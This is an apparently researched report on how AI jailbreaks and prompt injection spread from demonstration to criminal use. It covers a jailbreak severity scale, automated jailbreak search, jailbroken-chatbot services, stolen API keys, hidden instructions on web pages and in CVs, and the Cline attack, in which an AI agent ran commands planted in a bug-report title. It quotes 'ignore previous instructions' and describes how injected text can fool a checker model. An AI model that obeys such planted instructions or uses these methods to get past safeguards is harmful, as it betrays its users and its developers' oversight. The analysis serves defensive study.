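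Anthropic acknowledged that the stricter filter would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, users were complaining about restricted coding tasks and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the beginning of July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels. They run from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, through low, medium and high severity to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

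| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers significantly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

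The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors cannot lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

Discoverability and ease of weaponization together give a rough estimate of how far a technique is likely to spread. Discoverability is how many people could get hold of the technique, whether by copying it or by finding it themselves. Ease of weaponization is how many of those people could turn it into a working attack. A fixed text that anyone can paste would score high on ease of weaponization even if only one person has it. A widely known idea that takes an expert many attempts to apply would score high on discoverability but low on ease of weaponization.

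However, discoverability combines how secret a technique is with how difficult it is to think of, and the two can support different scores. Amazon's technique reached the government privately, which would justify a low score. But a high score would also be reasonable, because a programmer who hadn't heard of Amazon's report could easily think of asking a model to fix flaws in code.

Jailbreaks also become easier to find as attackers' tools improve. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs only a model's responses, not access to its parameters. As CNAS explains, the method starts with distorted versions of forbidden requests, some of which get past the safeguards. It uses the share that gets through as a score for improving the attack, and gradually reduces the distortion to nothing. The institute later found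 a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing. With Fable 5, it had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and one for longer tasks by AI agents within days. A technique that once took months of specialist work may therefore need a new discoverability score when better search methods become available.

One of Anthropic's worked examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to discover the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have learned of a way into a great many systems. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today provides no capability gain and is CJS-0.

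By this reasoning, Amazon's technique would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic was right that weaker models could produce everything it elicited. The assessor would stop there, without considering how easily the technique could spread. The dispute in June was mostly about capability gain, so the scale would not have settled it, although it might have shown what the two sides needed to test.

CNAS had proposed a rival scale on 26 June. It covers spread under a single criterion, diffusion, which ranges from one sophisticated team having the jailbreak, through groups that share methods, to open publication. It also distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a ready-made prompt, which takes less skill to use.

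### The withheld jailbreak and the question of misuse

On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced a new jailbreak, claimed it was universal, and said it would stay private for the time being to allow disclosure to developers. In June, Pliny had posted screenshots within two days of Fable 5's release. Publishing the new jailbreak would greatly raise its discoverability score on the CJS scale. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. The same prompt would score lower on discoverability while a trusted person kept it secret, though its other scores might still make it serious.

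No developer is known to have confirmed that Pliny's jailbreak worked or to have announced a fix, and the text does not appear to have become public. It is therefore unknown how long any fix took.

There is also no public evidence that criminals or state-linked groups used Pliny's withheld jailbreak or Amazon's technique. The government was concerned about what Russian and Chinese military intelligence might do. In June, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting around the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material. That review covered only the first days after the release. Misuse of Amazon's technique would also be hard to recognise, because an attacker's request to find flaws in code can look just like a request from the code's owner.

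Criminals wanted access to Claude's hacking abilities. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by 21 July, a Russian-speaking actor known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. No public evidence connects Trim's tool to Amazon's technique or to Pliny's, so the lag before first use can't be measured for either technique.

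## Criminal sale of jailbroken chatbots and stolen AI accounts

Trim's hacking tool is a recent product of a trade that began in spring 2023, when sellers on crime forums started charging for chatbots that would answer forbidden requests. A second trade supplies these sellers and attackers with stolen API keys and accounts.

### How a jailbreak becomes a product

The seller connects a website or chat bot to a hosted model, and a program adds a jailbreak prompt to each customer's request. If the model's developer blocks the prompt, the seller can replace it without the customer noticing. A seller who uses an open-weight model with little safety training needs no jailbreak but has to pay for the computers that run it.

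*Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) studied the early market using 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between 30 November 2022 and 12 October 2023. It found 25 advertisements for 14 malicious AI services. The earliest, for CodeGPT, appeared on 12 April 2023. CodeGPT relied on jailbreak prompts, which Reddit users had been posting since December 2022. Jailbreaking as a general technique therefore spread from hobbyists to criminals within about four months, and possibly sooner, because criminals may have used jailbreaks before anyone sold them.

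Some sellers probably also copied hobbyists' prompts. When Lin and colleagues got a service called EscapeGPT to reveal part of its hidden instructions, these closely resembled a prompt on a public jailbreak site, including the evil character the model was supposed to play. The seller's name, EscapeMatrix, was also similar to a phrase in the public prompt.

WormGPT, the best-known of the services, went on sale in July 2023 for €109 a month. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that its seller used, which received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September. The researchers paid for access but never received it, and forum users complained of the same thing. The seller later announced WormGPT's closure, blaming media pressure.

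Competitors used WormGPT's fame to advertise their own services. One seller called Evil-GPT the best alternative to WormGPT, and EscapeGPT's seller claimed to offer better performance for less money. Advertisements for such services rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023, and new names were still appearing in June 2024.

The developers of one much-reported service eventually admitted in a forum post that anyone could get the same results or better from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. They also said they had used GPT-J 6B, a freely available model. Hughes and colleagues, who found the post, don't name the service.

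### What the buyers got

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services and tested them with 31 malicious requests taken from the sellers' advertisements, sending each request three times. For malicious code, they checked whether the answer contained code that would compile into a program that runs. For phishing e-mails, they checked whether the text was easy to read and got past a spam filter.

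| Service | Price | What was behind it | Answers with code that compiled | Readable e-mails that passed the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% | 25% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 29% | 0% |
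| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An open-weight model, Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% | 0% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% | 0% |

More expensive chatbots weren't reliably better. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT didn't use a jailbreak, because the older OpenAI models they ran on had few restrictions.

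The services produced 50 programs that were supposed to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system. Only 22 compiled, and none of those worked when the researchers ran them against the real software. Many just printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. Seven of the services' programs did work on a training site with deliberately weak security, so the models could produce basic attacks but couldn't adapt them to a particular target.

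The services' phishing material was also easier to recognise than what criminals already had. Lin and colleagues showed 83 American adults a mixture of real and fraudulent e-mails and websites. The participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing e-mails, compared with 69% of phishing e-mails written before GPT-3.5 came out. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The test left out sender and web addresses, which people often use to spot a fraud, for both the services' material and the older material. These results are for 2023 models and would probably be very different with current ones.

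The services also depended heavily on companies that could cut them off. By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models behind them on 4 January, and two because their websites had gone offline. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting advertisements would have greatly overestimated the number of working services.

Free versions may have reached more people than the paid ones. Lin and colleagues found 198 malicious chatbots, 174 of which used GPT-3.5, on FlowGPT, the site where users were sharing packaged jailbreaks, and on a similar site called Poe. The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT had been used an average of 10,603 times, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the site. These are counts of uses rather than people, and many people probably tried the chatbots out of curiosity.

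### Xanthorox

The seller of Xanthorox, a more recent service, advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI that could write malware and ransomware on its own. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that the service ran on several commercial models, including Gemini. Its makers had connected the models to four open-source programs, including a chat interface and a set of hacking tools, so that the models could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Google shut down the accounts and projects it could link to the service.

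Xanthorox was more elaborate than WormGPT's early competitors, but its makers still hadn't built a model. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, criminals struggle to develop their own models and have made no breakthroughs in AI tools. Claiming that the model was self-hosted still helped the seller, because it suggested to customers that no AI company could see their requests. The requests actually went to Google and others.

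### Where stolen keys come from

A service that runs on commercial models needs API keys. Sellers can open their own accounts, but these cost money and the developer may close them. Many sellers use other people's keys instead.

Programmers often leave keys exposed in places such as public GitHub code, mobile apps, or containers (packages that hold a program with everything it needs to run). Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys. Other criminals break into poorly secured servers, or use prompt injection to get keys out of a company's AI system. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers regularly collect keys from One API and New API, programs popular with people whose governments block foreign AI services. Some installations of these programs still have their default passwords.

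The security company Sysdig named the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking" in May 2024. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* describes intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to try to reach Claude models through a victim's account, which could have cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. The intruders seemed to be using a reverse proxy, a server that passes on customers' requests without showing them the stolen credentials. This suggested that the intruders were selling access.

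Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) explains how such resellers work. Thieves first run scripts to check which stolen keys are valid, which models each key unlocks and what its spending limit is. The reseller then loads the working keys into a proxy, often a modified copy of a free program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which spreads customers' requests across them. The reseller replaces keys that owners cancel or that reach their spending limits, so the service continues even though an individual key may stop working quickly.

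Sysdig found a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. Over about four and a half days, its customers used 2.2 billion tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), which Sysdig estimated cost almost $50,000. At that rate, the reseller would have needed roughly 11,000 subscribers to cover the cost from their fees. Claude models on Amazon's cloud accounted for about two thirds of the tokens. The proxy held only one Amazon key when Sysdig looked, so one victim may have been paying for most of the usage, unless the reseller had already used up other Amazon keys.

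Many of the customers weren't hackers. Sysdig found active communities on 4chan and Discord whose members wanted the models for sexual content and role-play, and who used a text-sharing site to share links to proxies. Some AI companies also use resellers to copy rival models. The size of the stolen-access market is therefore a poor measure of how many criminals use AI for hacking.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

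Microsoft filed a lawsuit in a Virginia court on 19 December 2024 against ten unidentified people, accusing them of misusing its Azure OpenAI Service. By 10 January a judge had authorised the company to seize a website central to the operation, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). In February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139.

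Microsoft alleges in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that members of the network collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI accounts, and altered the services to produce forbidden material. They then sold access along with detailed instructions. Buyers used it largely to make sexual images, including fake intimate images of celebrities.

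Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them; and users. Only the creators had to understand how to get around the safeguards. The providers needed enough skill to change the tools and run a service, and the users needed none. Hughes and colleagues describe the same division of labour in the older trade in hacking tools.

After the seizure, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers blaming one another. Microsoft takes this as a sign that legal action disrupts and deters such networks. The legal action probably disrupted this network, but there were many other sellers. Sysdig reported in early February that it had found more than 20 proxies.

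### What a thief gains from a key

Besides free computing and someone else to take the blame, a stolen key gives its holder something to sell. Two groups in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how criminals use stolen keys. (GTG, for Generative Threat Group, is Anthropic's label for actors who abuse AI.)

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which fake versions of AI programs kept monitoring a victim's computer, so that when the victim reset a stolen login, the thieves also got the new one.

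GTG-50029, which Anthropic describes as a single French-speaking hacktivist, used stolen keys to target European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The attacker built a scanner that searched public containers for keys and tested them, then ran the campaign for a month using only the keys it found. A program on the attacker's computer switched between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

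Stolen keys make it harder for a developer to respond to misuse. Closing the account cuts off a paying customer, and the attacker may have other keys. The logs also record the attacker's activity under the customer's account, so the developer may date a group's first use of its model too late or miss it altogether.

### How soon new models reach the resellers

DeepSeek's models provide the best available measurement of how quickly proxies add support for a new model. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, and Sysdig found that one version of the proxy program supported it a few days later. The programmer behind that version added DeepSeek-R1 on 21 January 2025, one day after its release. Each addition required few changes, since the proxy only needed to send requests to another model.

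These dates show when the software was ready, not when someone first used a stolen key with it. Sysdig also found a proxy holding 55 DeepSeek keys, and published this on 7 February, 18 days after R1 came out. If the keys were stolen, R1 was available through stolen access within those 18 days. But Sysdig did not establish where the keys came from, and DeepSeek was cheap enough that a reseller might have paid for some of them.

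Access to a new model can spread much faster than a new attack technique. A reseller who already has customers and a supply of keys for a company's models can often offer the company's next model almost immediately, because the same keys may also work for it.

### What criminals say about these products

If jailbroken chatbots were turning unskilled people into capable hackers, some of them would probably discuss it. Hughes and colleagues looked for such discussions in CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and channels. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", then used a program to sort the threads by topic and show how interest changed over time.

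Two of the researchers then analysed 3,203 threads by hand. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The conclusions still rest on a small part of the archive.

Sellers advertised jailbroken or specially trained chatbots on most of the major forums until late 2024. Hughes and colleagues call these products "Dark AI". Forum members mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, and complained that the chatbots couldn't produce usable code without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. Interest had been falling since early 2024, as users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models.

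Beginners could more easily use ready-made scripts from the forums, which someone else had already tested. A chatbot's code may contain mistakes that a beginner can't recognise, let alone describe well enough for the chatbot to fix. Skilled programmers got more out of AI, and mostly used it for ordinary coding that needed no jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware for sale that incorporated a language model. They cite a separate study of 160 forum threads by Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, which also found very little successful use of custom criminal chatbots.

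AI was more useful in businesses that already relied on producing a lot of cheap material, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Some sellers also used it to make fake nude pictures of real women, and one charged $1 a picture in spring 2023. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see whether safeguards are working, since people wouldn't pay for something they could easily make themselves.

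The researchers also read a further sample of 575 threads from the first half of 2026. By then, forum users had widely adopted Claude for programming, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, and one user described combining two companies' models to get around refusals. The forums also had more obvious scams offering cheap access to Claude, which fits Anthropic's account of GTG-50021.

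The study covers only open forums, and its counts of AI discussion are probably too low because the topic program failed to place 43.7% of the threads from one site's AI sections in any topic. The findings also depend on the researchers' interpretation of posts, which they did not check with interviews, and people judge their own productivity badly. Hughes and colleagues accept that some criminals may have found real technical uses for AI without discussing them, and that a major innovation could still spread later.

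### Why Anthropic found wide adoption

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-linked group that used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that this practice had spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from government hackers to lone individuals.

The dates explain part of the difference from the forum study. The main forum sample ended on 10 December 2025, while Anthropic's cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026, when the models improved a great deal. But the forum researchers' 2026 sample covers most of the same months. It shows wide adoption of Claude, consistent with Anthropic's account, yet still no sign that beginners were catching up with experts. That sample is much smaller than the first, so it could have missed a recent change.

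The choice of people to study explains more, because the forum study deliberately left out governments and organised crime groups. Anthropic's report includes a Russian espionage group, suspected members of an established extortion collective, and a criminal with a history of breaking into hotel booking systems. These people already knew how to attack a network, so they should benefit most if AI mainly helps those with experience, as the forum study suggests. Anthropic's statement about classes of actor could also be true even if use is rare, since one successful hacktivist is enough to show that the method has reached hacktivists.

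It is harder to judge how much each side missed. A useful jailbroken chatbot would probably have left traces on the forums, since sellers advertised such products there. AI hacking tools such as PentAGI might not have, because anyone can download them for free and there is little reason for a market to form. Much of the trade in stolen access that Sysdig found was on Discord, 4chan and sellers' own websites. Anthropic can't see the people who tried a chatbot, got no useful help and went back to a ready-made script.

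The two still disagree about whether AI lets unskilled people carry out advanced attacks. Anthropic's best candidate for such a case is GTG-50029, in which one person ran a campaign that would once have needed a team. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats, but doesn't report what this person could do before using AI. Someone who thought of building a scanner for exposed keys and hiding their own requests among those of the keys' owners may well have had experience already. Until investigators know attackers' earlier abilities in some cases, the forum evidence is the better guide to what AI does for beginners.

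## Hidden instructions, from demonstration to live attacks

Unlike criminals who buy jailbroken chatbots for their own use, attackers who use prompt injection get a model to follow their instructions while it is working for someone else. The technique is slightly older than ChatGPT, and by early 2023 researchers had published much of what an attacker would need. Yet until late 2025, security companies found little real-world use of it beyond pranks and petty manipulation.

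### From naming to crime

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a text but obeyed an order in the text instead. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users immediately made it say absurd things, including a threat to overthrow the president.

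Those users typed their instructions straight to the bot. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could also leave instructions where a model would find them later. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open and followed text on it that the user couldn't see. They argued that the attack took little skill or money and could be used for fraud, data theft and worms. They also published all their demonstration prompts, so anyone could copy them.

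| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2022 | Twitter users hijack the recruitment bot | Worked, as a prank |
| February 2023 | Researchers demonstrate hidden instructions on Bing Chat | Worked, in tests |
| By October 2024 | Thousands of web pages contain instructions to AI systems | Mostly unknown |
| December 2025 | A scam page tries to fool an AI advertisement reviewer | No confirmed success |
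| 28 January 2026 | Somebody attacks the AI that reads bug reports for the coding tool Cline | Probably worked, motive unclear |
| Between December 2025 and August 2026 | A criminal takes API keys from an AI vendor's test system | Worked, for money |

The lag between the Bing Chat demonstration and the first malicious use depends on what counts as malicious. The scam page came about 34 months after the demonstration. The theft of the keys, the earliest of these cases with both a criminal motive and a confirmed success, came between 34 and 42 months after it. Both figures are upper limits on the lag.

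Google attributes the delay to attackers regarding injections as exotic and difficult, and to AI systems often being unable to carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attacker had taken control. If Greshake and colleagues were right that the attack took little effort from the start, attackers probably lacked a worthwhile target. A hijacked chatbot in 2023 could mislead its user, while many coding agents in 2026 can run commands on a computer that holds passwords.

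### Why models still confuse instructions with data

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type part of a command into the name field and the database will run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

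Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one field for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a version of GPT-3 with two such fields, but it still followed instructions in the data field. In April 2023 he added that truly separating the two looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

A database has fixed rules for telling a command from a value, whereas a language model has only learned from examples which parts of a long text to obey, and it can be wrong about a new text. It also can't ignore every instruction in the data. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the plumber's e-mail asks, the assistant has to follow instructions in the e-mail, though presumably not one to forward the user's bank statements.

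Developers now mark untrusted text so the model can recognise it, train models to rank the developer's instructions above others, and train them on known attacks. These measures help, but the AI-built attack in *Claudini* still succeeded in all 50 tests against a model trained specifically to resist injection. Using a second model to check for injections is only a partial defence, because the checker reads the same text and can be injected too. Willison gives an example in which the injected text included an instruction for the checker to report that nothing was wrong, and it did. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem one solves and moves on from.

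### Hidden instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added 3,346 records from Censys and a similar service, Shodan. A program looked for 3,963 typical phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and found 31,206 matches. The researchers checked the matches and removed about half, which were tutorials, news articles and other harmless text. That left 15,387 instances of prompt injection on 11,722 pages.

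In the Common Crawl part, that comes to about eight pages per million. The true number is higher, since the search would miss unusual wording and many non-English instructions. About 87% of the instances were invisible to human visitors. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display.

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense, or disrupt it in another way | 8,894 |
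| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots, for example by asking them to include a certain word | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal information | 13 |

The numbers add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class the disruptive instructions as offensive, but a site owner may want a scraper to produce nonsense so that nobody can reuse the site's pages. Site operators placed about 80% of all instances on their own sites. Some of the most common instructions ask for a story about a tiger or a unicorn, which looks more like a joke than an attack. Only the last two rows, about a tenth of the total, cover purposes that would clearly appeal to a fraudster or thief, and even these include instructions from people promoting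 an honest business.

### What repeated wording shows about copying

Khodayari and colleagues grouped instructions that shared most of their important words, ignoring details such as numbers. This produced 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instances. The researchers conclude that the practice is becoming routine, though they found no evidence of coordination.

A template can be common without having spread between people. Five of the ten most common templates appeared on only one or two hosts (websites or servers), yet together they made up 28% of all instances. In those cases, site owners had probably put the same text on hundreds of their own pages.

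Another template appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. Nearly the same number of instances, on nearly the same number of hosts, used one particular nonstandard header, so one administrator or one piece of server software may well have added the template to all of them, rather than a thousand people copying it from one another.

The most common template is better evidence of copying. It is an instruction to drop previous instructions and return random numbers, and it appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Many people could independently write the first part, since "ignore previous instructions" has become a well-known joke, but it is less likely that hundreds of them independently thought of asking for random numbers. They may have copied the template from each other, or installed the same add-on without reading the template.

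To find out how old the instructions were, the researchers looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. The figure was 77% at six months and 93% at three months. These figures cover only instructions that were still there in October 2025, not any that had been removed by then. When the researchers revisited the instructions in ordinary page elements in January 2026, 34% were gone, often because a job listing had expired or a form had changed.

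### How often they work

The researchers then chose 100 of the instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the injected instruction in 81 of them (1.6%).

Small models given plain text obeyed hidden instructions most often, at 8%. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. With the full page code, the average across all models fell to 1.1%. The format that included headers had an even lower rate, 0.2%, but partly because the input was too long and many models failed to produce a usable answer. The commercial closed models obeyed in 5 of 800 trials. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

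These low rates are for instructions that people had put on their own websites, many of them crude, so they don't measure what a skilled attacker could achieve against one chosen system. The tests also involved only summaries, and a summariser that obeys a hidden instruction can do little harm. But an attacker who reaches thousands of agents with access to payments could profit from a success rate of 1%.

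### Why Google's and Unit 42's findings differ

Google's researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for hidden instructions, used Gemini to sort the matches, and had people check the results. They reported in April 2026 that malicious cases had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the instructions were unsophisticated: pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, guidance for AI summaries, and self-promotion. A few aimed to steal data or delete files, but these mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners.

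*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is more alarming and describes attackers as actively weaponising the technique. Its main example is the scam page from December 2025, which advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some used invisible text, and others were in code or in several languages. They were labelled as numbered layers, and whoever wrote the page seems to have worked through a list of known methods, or had a program do it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed advertisement checker.

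Unit 42 also describes twelve other cases. One site tried to get agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to buy running shoes, and a third to write only praise for a spa in Costa Rica. A fourth told them to print the word "cabbage" five million times.

| | Khodayari and colleagues | Google | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus Censys and Shodan | Several Common Crawl editions | The company's own detection data |
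| What they published | 15,387 instances, sorted by purpose | The rise in malicious cases, without a total | Selected cases and percentages, without a total |
| Most common finding | Attempts to produce nonsense | Mostly pranks, guidance, self-promotion and deterrence | Attempts to produce irrelevant output, 28.6% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two companies classify similar material. Unit 42 rates an instruction by the harm it would do if it worked. It therefore rates a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as critical, even if the site's owner meant it as a joke and no AI ever obeys. Google's researchers took into account that such a simple command was unlikely to succeed. Unit 42's most common category is also the harmless one.

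The companies also searched different data. Unit 42's detection data should contain more fraudulent sites than a general web archive, and Unit 42 sells protection against such sites. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and none of the three studies covers private e-mail or documents. The studies differ in how often the instructions were concealed. Plainly visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods Unit 42 saw, while Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 236 visible instances out of 15,387 (about 1.5%).

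The 32% increase Google reported is hard to interpret without a total, since it could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Khodayari and colleagues found one host with 2,180 instances. If Google's malicious cases are similarly concentrated, a single site owner could be responsible for much of the rise.

Google's scans of public websites found no significant use of the prompts that security researchers had published in 2025 for getting data out of AI systems. Criminals may have preferred to use them in e-mails or against particular companies, where the scans wouldn't have found them.

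A third company, Forcepoint, reached a different view of who is behind the instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, its researchers found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but they found no sophisticated coordinated campaign. Shared wording alone doesn't prove organised tooling, since people copying a text by hand would leave the same pattern.

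### Job applicants, authors and marketers

Many people who use hidden instructions are not hackers. Job applicants put them in their CVs, hoping that an AI screening program will recommend them. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting job candidates, on 23 hosts.

In July 2025, the Guardian reported that scientists had hidden prompts in research manuscripts to get positive reviews. The trick can work only if a reviewer gives the manuscript to an AI, but the author doesn't need to know which one. It is essentially the applicant's trick with a different document, so someone who has heard of one can easily think of the other. That makes it hard to tell whether people copied the idea or came up with it independently.

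Businesses can also get the instructions ready-made, so a website's owner doesn't have to understand prompt injection to use it. Google found an elaborate instruction to promote a business that seemed to have been generated and inserted into a website by an automated marketing program. In February 2026, Microsoft described a related practice involving "summarize with AI" buttons, which open an assistant with a request already filled in. The website can add its own instruction to that request, such as to treat the company as a trusted source.

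These users probably spread the technique more widely than criminals do, because they have little to lose. An applicant who hides a line in his CV will rarely find out whether it worked, so useless instructions can spread as easily as effective ones. People who share jailbreaks can at least see whether the model answers.

### The attack on Cline

Cline is an AI coding tool with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up Claude to read and answer new bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude had permission to run commands. So an attacker could put instructions in a report's title and get Claude to run any program they chose. They could then tamper with files that Cline's release system would later use, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

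Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how he found the flaw and reported it to Cline on 1 January, then tried several more times to reach the company without a useful answer. He had tested the attack on a copy of the project, and that copy was public. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed what happened next from GitHub's archived records:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from Khan's report |
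|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately | 0 |
| 2 January | His test prompts are visible in the public copy | 1 |
| 28 January | An unknown person uses the technique on the real project | 27 |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the vulnerable system about 30 minutes later | 39 |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes an unauthorised version of Cline, and Cline revokes the stolen credential | 47 |

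The first-use lag was minus 12 days measured from Khan's article and 26 days measured from the day his tests became visible. The attacker's text included the same invented name for a helper program as Khan's tests, so the attacker almost certainly copied it. He may also have used Cacheract, a free tool Khan had written for tampering with such stored files. Khan found its characteristic traces in failed runs of Cline's release system between 31 January and 3 February.

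The fix lag for the flaw was 39 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for a response. Cline then deleted the wrong credential, so the stolen one worked for another eight days. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the unauthorised version was online for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' computers without asking them.

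Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, because the added program was harmless and the same account had been testing one of New Relic's repositories the day before. If so, this was a copied technique but not a criminal one, although a well-meaning bug hunter wouldn't normally install software on strangers' computers. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the credential. The injection is the most obvious route.

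Khan's finding builds on PromptPwnd, earlier research in which the security company Aikido described the same mistake in other projects' automated systems (The Hacker News, 2026). The general idea had thus spread from Aikido to the wider security community, but the attacker copied Khan's finished prompt. A capable attacker could have written his own from Aikido's description. Copying Khan's saved him that work and gave him a specific project to attack.

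### GTG-50020 and the AI companies

The clearest criminal success belongs to GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor who had broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies. In one of those intrusions, he took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then turned to the AI industry, according to Anthropic.

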